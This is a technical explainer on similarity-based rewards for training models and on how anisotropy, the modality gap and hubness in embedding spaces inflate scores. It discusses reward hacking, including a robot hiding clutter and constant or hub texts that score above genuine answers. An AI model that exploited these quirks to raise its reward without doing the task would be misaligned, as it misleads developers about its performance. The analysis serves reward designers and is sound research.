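# Hubness and anisotropy in embedding spaces as hazards for similarity-based rewards

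## What a similarity reward is and how it is computed

A similarity reward scores a machine-learning model's output by how closely it resembles examples of good work. A separate model, the encoder, first converts the output and the examples, which may be texts, images or camera frames, into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers treated as a point in space, and the reward is a function of the distance or angle between points. Developers train language and video models with such rewards, and researchers grade machine translations and image captions with nearly the same formulas.

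Embeddings tend to use some directions far more than others, which researchers call anisotropy. Embedding spaces also contain a few points, called hubs, that lie close to a great many others unrelated to them in meaning. This is known as hubness. Either property can give an output a high score for reasons that have little to do with its quality.

### Embeddings and how to compare them

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input of any length into a vector of fixed length $d$. The small sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 returns 384 numbers for any text. CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and text in one shared space, returns 512 in a common version. The individual numbers usually mean nothing to a reader, but the vectors' positions relative to one another carry information, and training determines those positions. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million web images with their captions,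 raising the similarity of each true pair and lowering that of mismatched pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, adapted an encoder in the same way, with Tibetan sentences and their Chinese translations as the true pairs. What closeness means therefore depends on the training pairs. For CLIP, it means roughly "this caption could belong to this image", which is a weaker claim than "this caption is accurate".

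The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$ with coordinates $u_i$ and $v_i$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},\qquad u\cdot v=\sum_i u_i v_i,\qquad \|u\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i u_i^2}.$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Euclidean distance, $\|u-v\|$, is the straight-line distance between the vectors, and it also depends on their lengths. When both vectors have length one, $\|u-v\|^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$, so a higher cosine always means a shorter distance. Many of the systems below scale their embeddings to length one first, so the choice between cosine and distance matters less for them than which references the formula uses and how it combines them.

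### Training on a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical signal. In the standard formalism, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) set out in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an agent in state $S_t$ takes an action $A_t$, and the environment returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return

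$$G_t=\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-t}R_{i+1},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For a language model, reinforcement learning often has only one step. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the reward comes once, at the end. The trainer samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The encoder stays frozen. Because the score depends on discrete words, the trainer cannot simply differentiate it with respect to the model's weights, which is why Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning. Papers in this literature often use PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each response with others to the same prompt.

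### One reference

The simplest similarity reward compares the candidate, meaning the output under evaluation, with a single reference. Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, has a strong "parent" model answer each prompt once, and then rewards a weaker "child" model for landing near that answer:

$$R=\big(\max(0,\cos(e_p,e_c))\big)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\ge 1.$$

Here $e_p$ is the embedding of the parent's answer and $e_c$ that of the child's. The maximum clips negative cosines to zero. The power $\alpha$ spreads out high cosines. With $\alpha=3$, cosines of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.73 and 0.22, so the better answer gets over three times the reward instead of one and a half times. The parent was gpt-4o-mini, the children were two sizes of GPT-2, and the tasks were small, such as giving an antonym or naming the colour that two others make when mixed.

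The reference can come from a person instead of a model. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) train a model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, using tutors' explanations as references.

### A bank of references

Often no single right answer exists, but a record of past successes does. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, train a small model to write posts for the social network Bluesky. Nobody can publish thousands of trial posts to see how they fare, so they score each new post $y$ against a bank $\mathcal{H}$ of old ones:

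$$R(y)=\max_{y'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\cos(e_y,e_{y'})\cdot w(y')\big].$$

The weight $w(y')$ is the old post's success, rescaled so that the least successful post in the bank gets 0 and the most successful gets 1 (if all are equal, each gets 0.5). Success is measured as 9 points per repost, 4 per reply and 1 per like, minus the author's usual level. Krishnan and Evans use the maximum rather than an average so that one strong resemblance to a very successful post can determine the score. The formula doesn't include the article that the new post is supposed to be about, so a resemblance to a popular post on another subject counts in full.

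Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose a bank for robots. A robot that has learned a task by imitation already has recordings of successful attempts and a visual encoder. They take the last camera image of each successful demonstration, embed it, and keep the embeddings as the bank $\mathcal{Z}$ for that task. A new attempt ends in an image with embedding $z$, and its score is

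$$d(z)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}_k(z)}\|z-u\|^2,\qquad s(z)=\exp\!\big[-d(z)/\tau\big].$$

$\mathcal{N}_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ bank embeddings nearest to $z$, so $d$ is a mean squared distance. The exponential turns $d$ into a score that equals 1 at distance zero and falls as the distance grows. A smaller $\tau$ makes the score fall faster. Optionally, the reward is the lowest score over a short window of images after the attempt, so that one frame that scores high by chance can't earn a high reward. Schaffer and colleagues warn that $s$ is not a probability of success.

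The reward is so far a proposal, and the paper reports no training with it. Using imitation alone, the robot arm learned from 245 demonstrations of putting a small green cube into a container and succeeded in 28 of 50 trials. The paper does propose an informative test of the reward, in which the score should accept at least 90% of true successes and at most 2% of failures, including near misses such as a cube beside the container or still in the gripper above it.

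### Word by word, and across images and text

A single vector for a whole text can hide which parts match. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced in *BERTScore* as a measure of translation and caption quality, works on tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads. Each token gets its own embedding, which also depends on the words around it. For a reference $x$ with token embeddings $\mathbf{x}_i$ and a candidate $\hat{x}$ with token embeddings $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$, all of length one,

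$$R_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,\qquad P_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,\qquad F_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{2\,P_{\text{BERT}}R_{\text{BERT}}}{P_{\text{BERT}}+R_{\text{BERT}}}.$$

Recall, $R_{\text{BERT}}$, is the average cosine between each reference token and its best match in the candidate. Precision, $P_{\text{BERT}}$, is the average cosine between each candidate token and its best match in the reference, and $F_{\text{BERT}}$ combines the two. These scores are attractive because they tolerate paraphrase. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", the older word-overlap measures BLEU and METEOR rate "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

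CLIPScore drops the written reference and compares a caption with the image itself. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define it for a caption embedding $c$ and an image embedding $v$ as

$$\text{CLIP-S}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0).$$

The score includes the factor 2.5 because the observed cosines ranged only from about 0 to about 0.4 and were never negative. When human captions are available, a second version takes the harmonic mean of this score and the candidate's highest cosine with any human caption.

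BERTScore and CLIP-based similarity both began as measures for evaluating finished systems. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines them in one training reward. The model takes a film clip, describes it and then generates a line of dialogue in character. BERTScore compares the line with the reference line, and CLIP cosine similarity compares the description with frames of the clip. One variant of the reward uses only the best-matching frame.

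### The same two candidates under different formulas

The choice of formula can determine which output gets the highest reward. For example, the references could be three unit vectors in two dimensions, $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0.28,0.96)$ and $C=(-0.6,0.8)$. Candidate $P=(0.8,0.6)$ is halfway between $A$ and $B$ in angle, with a cosine of 0.8 to each and 0 to $C$. Candidate $Q=(-0.8,0.6)$ is close to $C$, with a cosine of 0.96, but its cosine is only 0.352 to $B$ and −0.8 to $A$.

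| Formula | Score of P | Score of Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped cosine to A alone | 0.80 | 0 | P |
| Clipped cosine to C alone | 0 | 0.96 | Q |
| Weighted maximum, three equally successful references (weights 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.48 | Q |
| Two nearest references, exponential with τ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | P |

In the last row, $P$ has a squared distance of 0.4 to both $A$ and $B$, so its mean is 0.4. $Q$ has a squared distance of 0.08 to $C$ but 1.296 to $B$, its next neighbour, so its mean is 0.688 and it loses to $P$. With $k=1$ the result flips, and $Q$ scores 0.92 against 0.67 for $P$. The result under the weighted maximum also flips if $C$ was the least successful of the three, because $C$'s weight then drops to zero.

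Which ranking is right depends on what the references are. If they are separate acceptable outcomes, such as a part in the left, middle or right tray, then $Q$ has nearly reproduced one of them, while $P$ may show a part on the rim between two trays. If they are noisy records of one good outcome, agreeing with two of them is better evidence than nearly matching one. The formulas do not distinguish these cases. In a large bank, the $k$ nearest references will often belong to the same outcome, and the disagreement between the rankings should then shrink.

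### Why developers use them, and where

The main attraction of a similarity reward is its density. Plashchinsky compares the cosine reward with a binary reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A weak model almost never produces the correct answer, so the binary reward is nearly always zero and provides almost no training signal, whereas the cosine reward distinguishes a near miss from nonsense.

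A similarity reward is cheaper to compute than the common alternative, which is to have a large language model judge each response. Pappone and colleagues describe that approach as slow, expensive and prone to biases such as favoring long answers. Their encoder has 600 million parameters and needs one pass per text. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image–caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. No person has to rate the outputs, but somebody or something still has to supply the references, whether tutors, a stronger model or the people who drove the robot through its demonstrations.

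Similarity rewards were used for a variety of tasks in 2025 and 2026, usually combined with other terms. Zhang and colleagues reward Tibetan headlines and Tibetan–Chinese translations for their cosine similarity to a reference text. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) averages the cosine between a generated program and a reference program with the overlap in the names they define. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, combines a sentence cosine with checks for contradiction and matching names, then gives a reward of +1 or −1 depending on a threshold. *UniMo* (2026) rewards generated human movement for its cosine similarity to both recorded movement and the caption used as the prompt. A defect in the cosine does less harm in mixtures like these than in Plashchinsky's reward, which uses only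 the cosine.

### The shared assumption, and reward hacking

All these formulas assume that closeness in the embedding space tracks closeness in what the designers want. The similarity scores must rank outputs correctly, at least among those the model will produce, but their exact values need not be right.

For ordinary outputs the assumption holds fairly well. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on 32,000 images, each with a correct caption and a copy in which one noun phrase was wrong (such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle"). It rated the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it still misordered about one pair in eight. Nobody wrote the false captions to score well, but training searches for outputs that do, so good agreement on a fixed test set is weaker support for a reward than for a grading tool.

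Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot whose reward is for less visible clutter, and which could earn it by hiding things under tables. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a sign that one can look for during training. Write $\hat{J}(\pi)$ for the measured reward of a policy and $J(\pi)$ for its true performance on the task. The sign is a step from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$ at which

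$$\hat{J}(\pi_{t+1})>\hat{J}(\pi_t)\quad\text{while}\quad J(\pi_{t+1})<J(\pi_t).$$

The paper adds that this misses exploits that are present from the start or that leave true performance unchanged. It also cautions against subtracting $J$ from $\hat{J}$ unless both use the same scale. A cosine and a success rate use different scales, so anyone training on a similarity reward has to track the two separately.

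A reward can be hackable before any training takes place. Skalse and colleagues (2022) define a proxy reward as hackable if it ranks some policy strictly above one that is truly better, a definition that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates. In the example with three references, suppose one policy always produces $P$ and another always produces $Q$. The formulas rank these policies in opposite orders, so at least one formula is hackable unless the designers are indifferent between the two policies.

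Developers of these rewards expect some outputs to score higher than they should. Zhang and colleagues added a check on the script of each output because a multilingual encoder may give high scores to text that mixes languages. Plashchinsky warns more generally of generic or templated responses that score well without doing all that the task requires.

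## How a direction shared by all embeddings inflates similarity

If an encoder spread its embeddings evenly over all directions, the cosine similarity between unrelated texts would average 0. With most encoders the average is well above 0, because nearly all the embeddings have a component in the same direction. The mean vector $m$, the average of the embeddings of many varied inputs, measures this shared component. Embeddings that point in all directions cancel out, which leaves $m$ close to zero, so a long $m$ is a sign of a shared direction.

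A direction shared by all embeddings is one of two forms of anisotropy. The other is unequal variance, where embeddings differ from one another mainly along a few directions. The average cosine of random pairs detects only the first form. As *IsoScore* (2021) points out, subtracting the mean from every embedding makes the embeddings look perfectly isotropic by this measure, however unevenly they are spread around the mean.

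### How researchers found it, and how large it is now

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) examines the word vectors that a Transformer learned when trained to translate English into German. The Transformer is the network design behind most current language models. Almost every pair of words had a positive cosine, and all the vectors lay in a narrow cone, whereas vectors from Word2Vec, an older method, spread out around the origin.

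Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found the same in the vectors that language models compute for a word in its sentence. In GPT-2, the average cosine between two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A cosine therefore means little without a baseline. If random pairs of words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair.

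Those models were not trained to compare sentences. Among encoders that were, the length of the mean embedding varies widely. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) averaged the embeddings of 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 encoders. The means had lengths from 0.19 to 0.86, and the maximum is 1 for embeddings of length one. They chose to include encoders with long means, so their sample doesn't show how common such encoders are. Language models not tuned for similarity usually inflate it more. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports an average similarity between random sentences of 0.78 to 0.98 in four Turkish models.

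The direction of $m$ depends mostly on the encoder. Ren and colleagues recomputed $m$ for one multilingual encoder from Wikipedia text in ten languages, and it had a cosine of 0.97 with the mean for English alone. Shared wording also affects the mean. When they put the same classification instruction in front of every sentence, the mean's length grew from 0.85 to 0.93 and its direction turned by about 30 degrees. A reference bank whose examples share a topic or a template should therefore have a longer mean than Wikipedia does, and part of that mean will carry legitimate information about whether an output is on topic.

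### The four parts of a similarity score

Let $m$ be the mean of the reference bank, and let all embeddings have length one. Write the candidate's embedding as $m+u$ and a reference's embedding as $m+v$, so that $u$ and $v$ are what remains of each after taking away the mean. Their cosine is then

$$(m+u)\cdot(m+v)=\|m\|^2+m\cdot u+m\cdot v+u\cdot v.$$

The first term is the same for every pair. The second, $m\cdot u$, is the candidate bias, which depends only on the candidate and so is the same for every reference. The third is the corresponding bias for the reference. Only the last term, $u\cdot v$, depends on whether the two embeddings match beyond the direction all embeddings share.

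For example, suppose a large bank of three-dimensional embeddings has equal numbers of references at $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$. Its mean is $(0.6, 0, 0)$. The table gives the scores of five candidates against the reference $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, whose own bias is zero.

| Candidate | Constant | Candidate bias | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated: (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
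| Slightly related: (0.6, 0.79, 0.125) | 0.36 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Unrelated, leaning towards the mean: (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Exactly along the mean: (1, 0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Copy of the reference: (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The third candidate has nothing in common with the reference except the shared direction, and it still beats the second, which has a little.

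When several candidates are scored against one reference, the constant and the reference bias are the same for all of them and can't change the ranking. A high average cosine is therefore harmless in itself. The ranking goes wrong when candidates differ more in $m\cdot u$ than in $u\cdot v$, and we can't tell whether they do from the average cosine over random pairs.

The constant does matter in formulas that do more than compare cosines. The reward that Krishnan and Evans use for social-media posts multiplies a new post's cosine with each old post by the old post's success, then takes the maximum. Suppose unrelated posts have a cosine of 0.7. A new post that closely resembles a middling one (cosine 0.9, weight 0.5) scores 0.45 against it, but scores 0.7 against the most successful post in the bank (cosine 0.7, weight 1), which is unrelated to it. With such an encoder, the reward would mostly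 reflect the top post's weight. The problem would largely disappear with an encoder that gives unrelated posts an average cosine close to 0.

### What random text earns, and what a constant answer earns

The identity also gives the average score of two embeddings drawn independently from the bank. Both $u$ and $v$ average to zero, so the last three terms vanish and only $\|m\|^2$ remains. (This counts the occasional pairing of a reference with itself. For $N$ references and distinct pairs only, the average is $(N\|m\|^2-1)/(N-1)$, which is noticeably lower when the bank is small.)

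Published measurements fit this well. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the average cosine of random pairs from a different collection of texts, for some of the encoder families that Ren and colleagues tested.

| Encoder | Length of mean (Ren and colleagues) | Its square | Average cosine of random pairs (Parupudi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
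| BGE-base | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The match is approximate partly because the releases may differ. For E5, for example, Ren and colleagues used a version trained to follow instructions.

Suppose a model gives the same answer to every prompt, and that answer's embedding $c$ has length one. Its average cosine with the bank is $c\cdot m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\|m\|$, with equality when $c$ points exactly along $m$. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, use this result to show that the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to a set of images is the average of the images' normalised embeddings.

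Because $\|m\|$ is less than 1, it is larger than its own square, so the best constant answer always scores higher on average than random text. If random pairs average 0.36, then $\|m\|=0.6$ and the constant answer averages 0.6. That is higher than the score of a genuine attempt that gets 0.5, even though the constant answer contains no information about the prompt. The constant answer also does better under a reward based on squared distance, because its average squared distance is 0.8, compared with 1.28 for random text.

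How much this matters depends on how far the constant answer gets towards a perfect score. Random text averages $\|m\|^2$ and a perfect copy scores 1. The constant answer covers this fraction of the distance between them:

$$\frac{\|m\|-\|m\|^2}{1-\|m\|^2}=\frac{\|m\|}{1+\|m\|}.$$

That is 16% for the shortest mean in Ren and colleagues' sample, 37.5% when $\|m\|=0.6$, and 46% for the longest, and it is always below half. So even with a very anisotropic encoder, a policy has little to gain from switching to a constant answer if its own answers are much closer to their references than to random text. Weak policies, which developers hope a dense reward will help, have more to gain.

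The calculation concerns vectors, but a language model can only produce text, and there may be no text whose embedding points along $m$. If a candidate's embedding makes an angle $\theta$ with $m$, its average score across the bank is $\|m\|\cos\theta$. With $\|m\|=0.6$, a typical text lies about 53 degrees from $m$, and a text would have to come within 34 degrees to average more than 0.5. Ordinary sentences may rarely come that close. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that found text embeddings concentrated near the edge of their cone, with few in the middle. But encoders also accept strings that no person would write, and Deguchi and colleagues had to search by computer for a text that scores well against many images at once. A candidate also doesn't need to point exactly along $m$. In the three-dimensional example, leaning partway toward $m$ was enough to beat a slightly relevant answer.

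### Where the shared direction comes from

Gao and colleagues blame the way language models learn to predict words. At each position the model computes a vector $h$, the hidden state, and gives word $l$ a probability $p_l$ that grows with the dot product of $h$ and the word's own vector $w_l$. One step of training with step size $\eta$ changes the word vectors by

$$\Delta w_l=\eta\,(1-p_l)\,h\ \text{ if } l \text{ is the correct word},\qquad \Delta w_l=-\eta\,p_l\,h\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

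At each training step, the correct word's embedding moves towards the hidden state and all the others move away from it. A rare word is almost never correct, so nearly all its moves are away from hidden states, and all rare words move in much the same direction. Gao and colleagues prove that the embedding of a word that never appears would drift without limit if all the hidden states lie on one side of some plane through the origin. They argue that layer normalisation, a standard component of Transformers, makes this condition very likely in practice. A further theorem suggests that rare words end up close to where they would be if they never appeared. The argument assumes that the hidden states already lie to one side, so it explains the lopsidedness of the word embeddings partly by that of the hidden states.

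The best evidence for this account comes from an intervention in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021), where freezing the vectors of rare tokens during training mitigated the problem for all tokens, including frequent ones. But this evidence is about a language model's table of word vectors, not a sentence encoder's output, which the network computes from the whole input.

Rare words can't be the only cause of anisotropy. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, also found it in models that read characters or bytes and so have small vocabularies with few or no rare items. Those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic. In speech models, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer.

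Godey and colleagues' own explanation is self-attention, which determines how much each token in a Transformer draws on every other by using the dot product of a "query" vector from one token and a "key" vector from another. For attention to concentrate on a few tokens, some of these products must be large, which is easier when queries and keys share a strong common direction. When the researchers added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained Transformer layer, attention became more concentrated as the added vector grew longer. They also followed a BERT model through its training. As its attention grew more concentrated, the average query and the average key came to point in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last.

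That second result comes from a single training run, and the two trends could have a common cause. Among image models, the Transformer MiT has evenly spread representations, and another Transformer, ViT, has low average cosines in every layer. These exceptions make "inherent" in the paper's title look too strong. Most of the convolutional networks they tested, an older design for images, had evenly spread representations, which does fit their account.

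Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found a cone even without training or self-attention. In a ResNet, a convolutional network, with random weights, the embeddings of pairs of images had an average cosine of 0.99. The effect persisted when the inputs were noise. In simpler networks with random weights, the cone depended on the nonlinear function that follows each layer. There was almost no cone without one, while two layers with the sigmoid function, whose outputs are all positive, were enough to reach 0.99. Liang and colleagues also prove that a wide random layer followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, very probably increases the cosine of two vectors of similar length, unless they are already very close. Some increase is expected because vectors with no negative coordinates can't have a negative dot product.

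These accounts are compatible, since a network's design can give it a cone that training can then narrow or widen. For the encoders used in rewards, training seems to matter more. In Ren and colleagues' list, the mean embedding has length 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.82 for GIST-all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is the same encoder trained further. Between the first release of bge-base-en and version 1.5, the length fell from 0.82 to 0.59. None of the theories predicts these lengths, and Ren and colleagues leave the cause open. Finding $\|m\|$ for a particular encoder and bank therefore requires measuring it, which takes one pass over the references.

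### Why images and captions have low cosines

CLIP scores captions against images using two encoders, and the embeddings from each form their own cone. Liang and colleagues embedded 5,000 images and their captions and found the two sets in completely separate regions, with a distance of 0.82 between the mean image embedding $m_I$ and the mean caption embedding $m_T$. Researchers call this separation the modality gap, and *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures it by the same distance in models for medical images.

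With two means, the constant in the four-part identity becomes $m_I\cdot m_T$, which is the average cosine of an image and a random caption. It follows from the size of the gap:

$$m_I\cdot m_T=\tfrac12\left(\|m_I\|^2+\|m_T\|^2-\|m_I-m_T\|^2\right).$$

Liang and colleagues report average cosines of 0.47 between CLIP's images and 0.51 between its captions. If these figures apply to the same version of CLIP as the gap of 0.82, the constant is about $\tfrac12(0.47+0.51-0.67)\approx 0.15$. Correct captions score only a little higher. The human captions that Deguchi and colleagues tested had CLIPScores from 0.43 to 1.08, averaging 0.76. Dividing by CLIPScore's factor of 2.5 gives cosines from 0.17 to 0.43, averaging 0.30. The constant and the best scores thus lie in a narrow positive band, and about half of an average correct caption's cosine is the constant that any caption would get.

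The reason that training leaves true pairs so far apart lies in CLIP's loss function. For image $a_i$ with caption $b_i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, half of the loss is the average over $i$ of

$$-\log\frac{\exp(a_i\cdot b_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(a_i\cdot b_j/\tau)},$$

and the other half does the same with images and captions exchanged. Adding the same number to every cosine changes nothing here, so only the lead of the true caption over the others counts. The temperature $\tau$ sets how large that lead must be. CLIP's is 0.01, and at that value a lead of 0.15 multiplies the true caption's odds against a wrong one by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. Moving the pair closer together would hardly reduce the loss. At a temperature of 1, the same lead would multiply the odds by only 1.16.

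Liang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They trained CLIP further at six temperatures, and the gap shrank steadily as the temperature rose. When they manually shifted the two sets of embeddings towards each other, the loss at CLIP's own temperature increased. In a small simulation, they traced this increase to pairs in which an image lies closer to the wrong caption than to its own.

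Researchers still disagree about how much random initialisation contributes to the gap. Liang and colleagues trained two models from scratch. One started with an ordinary gap of 1.19 and ended at 1.30. For the other, they rotated the caption embeddings before training to close the gap almost completely, and it ended at 0.75. They concluded that initialisation and the loss both contribute. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removes the previously proposed causes in an idealised setting, still finds a gap after training, and therefore attributes it to contrastive training, the kind used for CLIP. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) also cites experiments in which neither initialisation nor differences between the two kinds of data accounted for the gap in CLIP. The case against the loss as a cause is weak, since training reopened a gap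 that Liang and colleagues had almost closed. Initialisation may still affect the gap's size, at least in training runs as small as theirs.

For a reward or score that compares captions with images, the constant vector with the highest average similarity points along the mean of the image embeddings. Using the same figures as before, its similarity to all images would average about $\sqrt{0.47}\approx 0.69$, more than twice the 0.30 average for human captions. Ordinary captions are far from this vector because a gap separates their embeddings from those of images. The search by Deguchi and colleagues produced text whose embedding lay outside the caption region and closer to the images.

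## Why some points are close to almost everything

In the three-dimensional example above, the vector along the mean scored 0.6 against every reference. Hubs in real embedding collections have a milder form of the same property, and they are usually more common in high-dimensional spaces than in low-dimensional ones.

### Counting neighbours

Pick a small number $k$ and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of every point in a dataset $D$ of $n$ points. Write $\mathcal{N}_k(y)$ for the neighbours of $y$. The k-occurrence of a point $x$ is the number of other points that have $x$ among their neighbours:

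$$O_k(x)=\#\{\,y\in D,\ y\neq x:\ x\in\mathcal{N}_k(y)\,\}.$$

A hub is a point with an unusually high k-occurrence, and an antihub is a point whose k-occurrence is zero. Each point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours, so k-occurrences always average $k$, and a hub's high count lowers the average for the other points. The cut-off for a hub is a convention. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* (2020) sets it at two standard deviations above the mean, while Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, require ten times the mean.

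The usual measure of hubness for a whole dataset is the skewness of the k-occurrences, where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation:

$$S_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left(\frac{O_k(x)-k}{\sigma}\right)^{3}.$$

It is 0 when the distribution is symmetric, and Nielsen and colleagues consider 3 already high. Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), in *scikit-hubness*, a software package for measuring and reducing hubness, also offer the Robin Hood index. This is the share of all neighbour places that would have to move from popular points to unpopular ones for every point to end up with $k$:

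$$H_k=\frac{1}{2kn}\sum_x |O_k(x)-k|.$$

Suppose $k=1$ and there are ten points. One is the nearest neighbour of five others, five are each the nearest neighbour of one other, and four are the nearest neighbour of none. The skewness is 2.1 and the Robin Hood index is 0.4. The two measures can diverge in larger datasets. Skewness cubes each deviation, so a single extreme hub can raise it a lot, whereas the Robin Hood index changes little until many places in the nearest-neighbour lists are unevenly shared.

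Strong hubs cannot form in very low dimensions. A point can be the nearest neighbour of at most 2 others on a line, 5 in a plane and 11 in three-dimensional space. This limit grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Hubs in Space*, the paper that established hubness as a general phenomenon, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) drew 10,000 random points in spaces of different dimension. Using Euclidean distance, they counted how often each point was among the 5 nearest neighbours of another point (its 5-occurrences).

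| Dimension | Skewness, points uniform in a cube | Skewness, Gaussian points | Rank correlation of 5-occurrence with distance from the mean, Gaussian points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

The last column shows where the hubs are. A point's distance from the centre of the data has almost no bearing on its popularity in three dimensions, but nearly determines it in 20 or 100.

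### The Gaussian case, step by step

Suppose each coordinate of each point in $d$ dimensions is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of a point, $\|x\|^2$, is then a sum of $d$ terms that each average 1, so it has mean $d$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2d}$. In 100 dimensions, the squared length has mean 100 and standard deviation about 14, so the length is about 10 with a standard deviation of 0.7. As the dimension increases, the average length grows but its standard deviation stays at 0.7, so the points form a thin shell around an almost empty centre.

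The dot product of two independent points has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the two lengths gives a cosine of roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. In the identity

$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,x\cdot y,$$

the last term is therefore usually small next to the other two, and the squared distance is roughly the sum of the squared lengths. Two typical points in 100 dimensions are at a squared distance of 200. The centre is at a squared distance of only 100 from a typical point.

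All these distances are nearly equal, which researchers call distance concentration. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives how fast it sets in when coordinates are independent and identically distributed. If the squared difference in one coordinate has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of distance}}{\text{mean distance}}\approx\frac{\sigma}{2\mu\sqrt{d}}.$$

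For Gaussian points, $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=\sqrt8$, so the ratio is 7% in 100 dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues show the same effect with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points in 300 dimensions, where most distances are around 25 and none is below 20.

When distances differ so little, a small systematic advantage can decide which point is nearest, and points closer to the centre have one. Shigeto, Shimbo and Matsumoto (2018), in *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification*, give its size. Take two Gaussian points whose coordinates have variance $s^2$ and whose squared lengths differ by $\gamma$ standard deviations. On average, the shorter one is nearer to a random point by

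$$\Delta=\gamma\,s^2\sqrt{2d}$$

in squared distance. With $s=1$, $d=100$ and $\gamma=2$, that is 28. A point with a squared length of 72 is at an average squared distance of 172 from the rest of the data, compared with 200 for a typical point, and it has this head start with every other point at once.

The head start is large compared with the natural variation. In 100 dimensions, the squared distance between two points has a variance of 800, of which each point's length contributes 200 and the dot product contributes 400. So a quarter of the variance comes from one point's distance from the centre, regardless of the other point. For Euclidean distance, that quarter corresponds to the candidate bias in the four-part identity.

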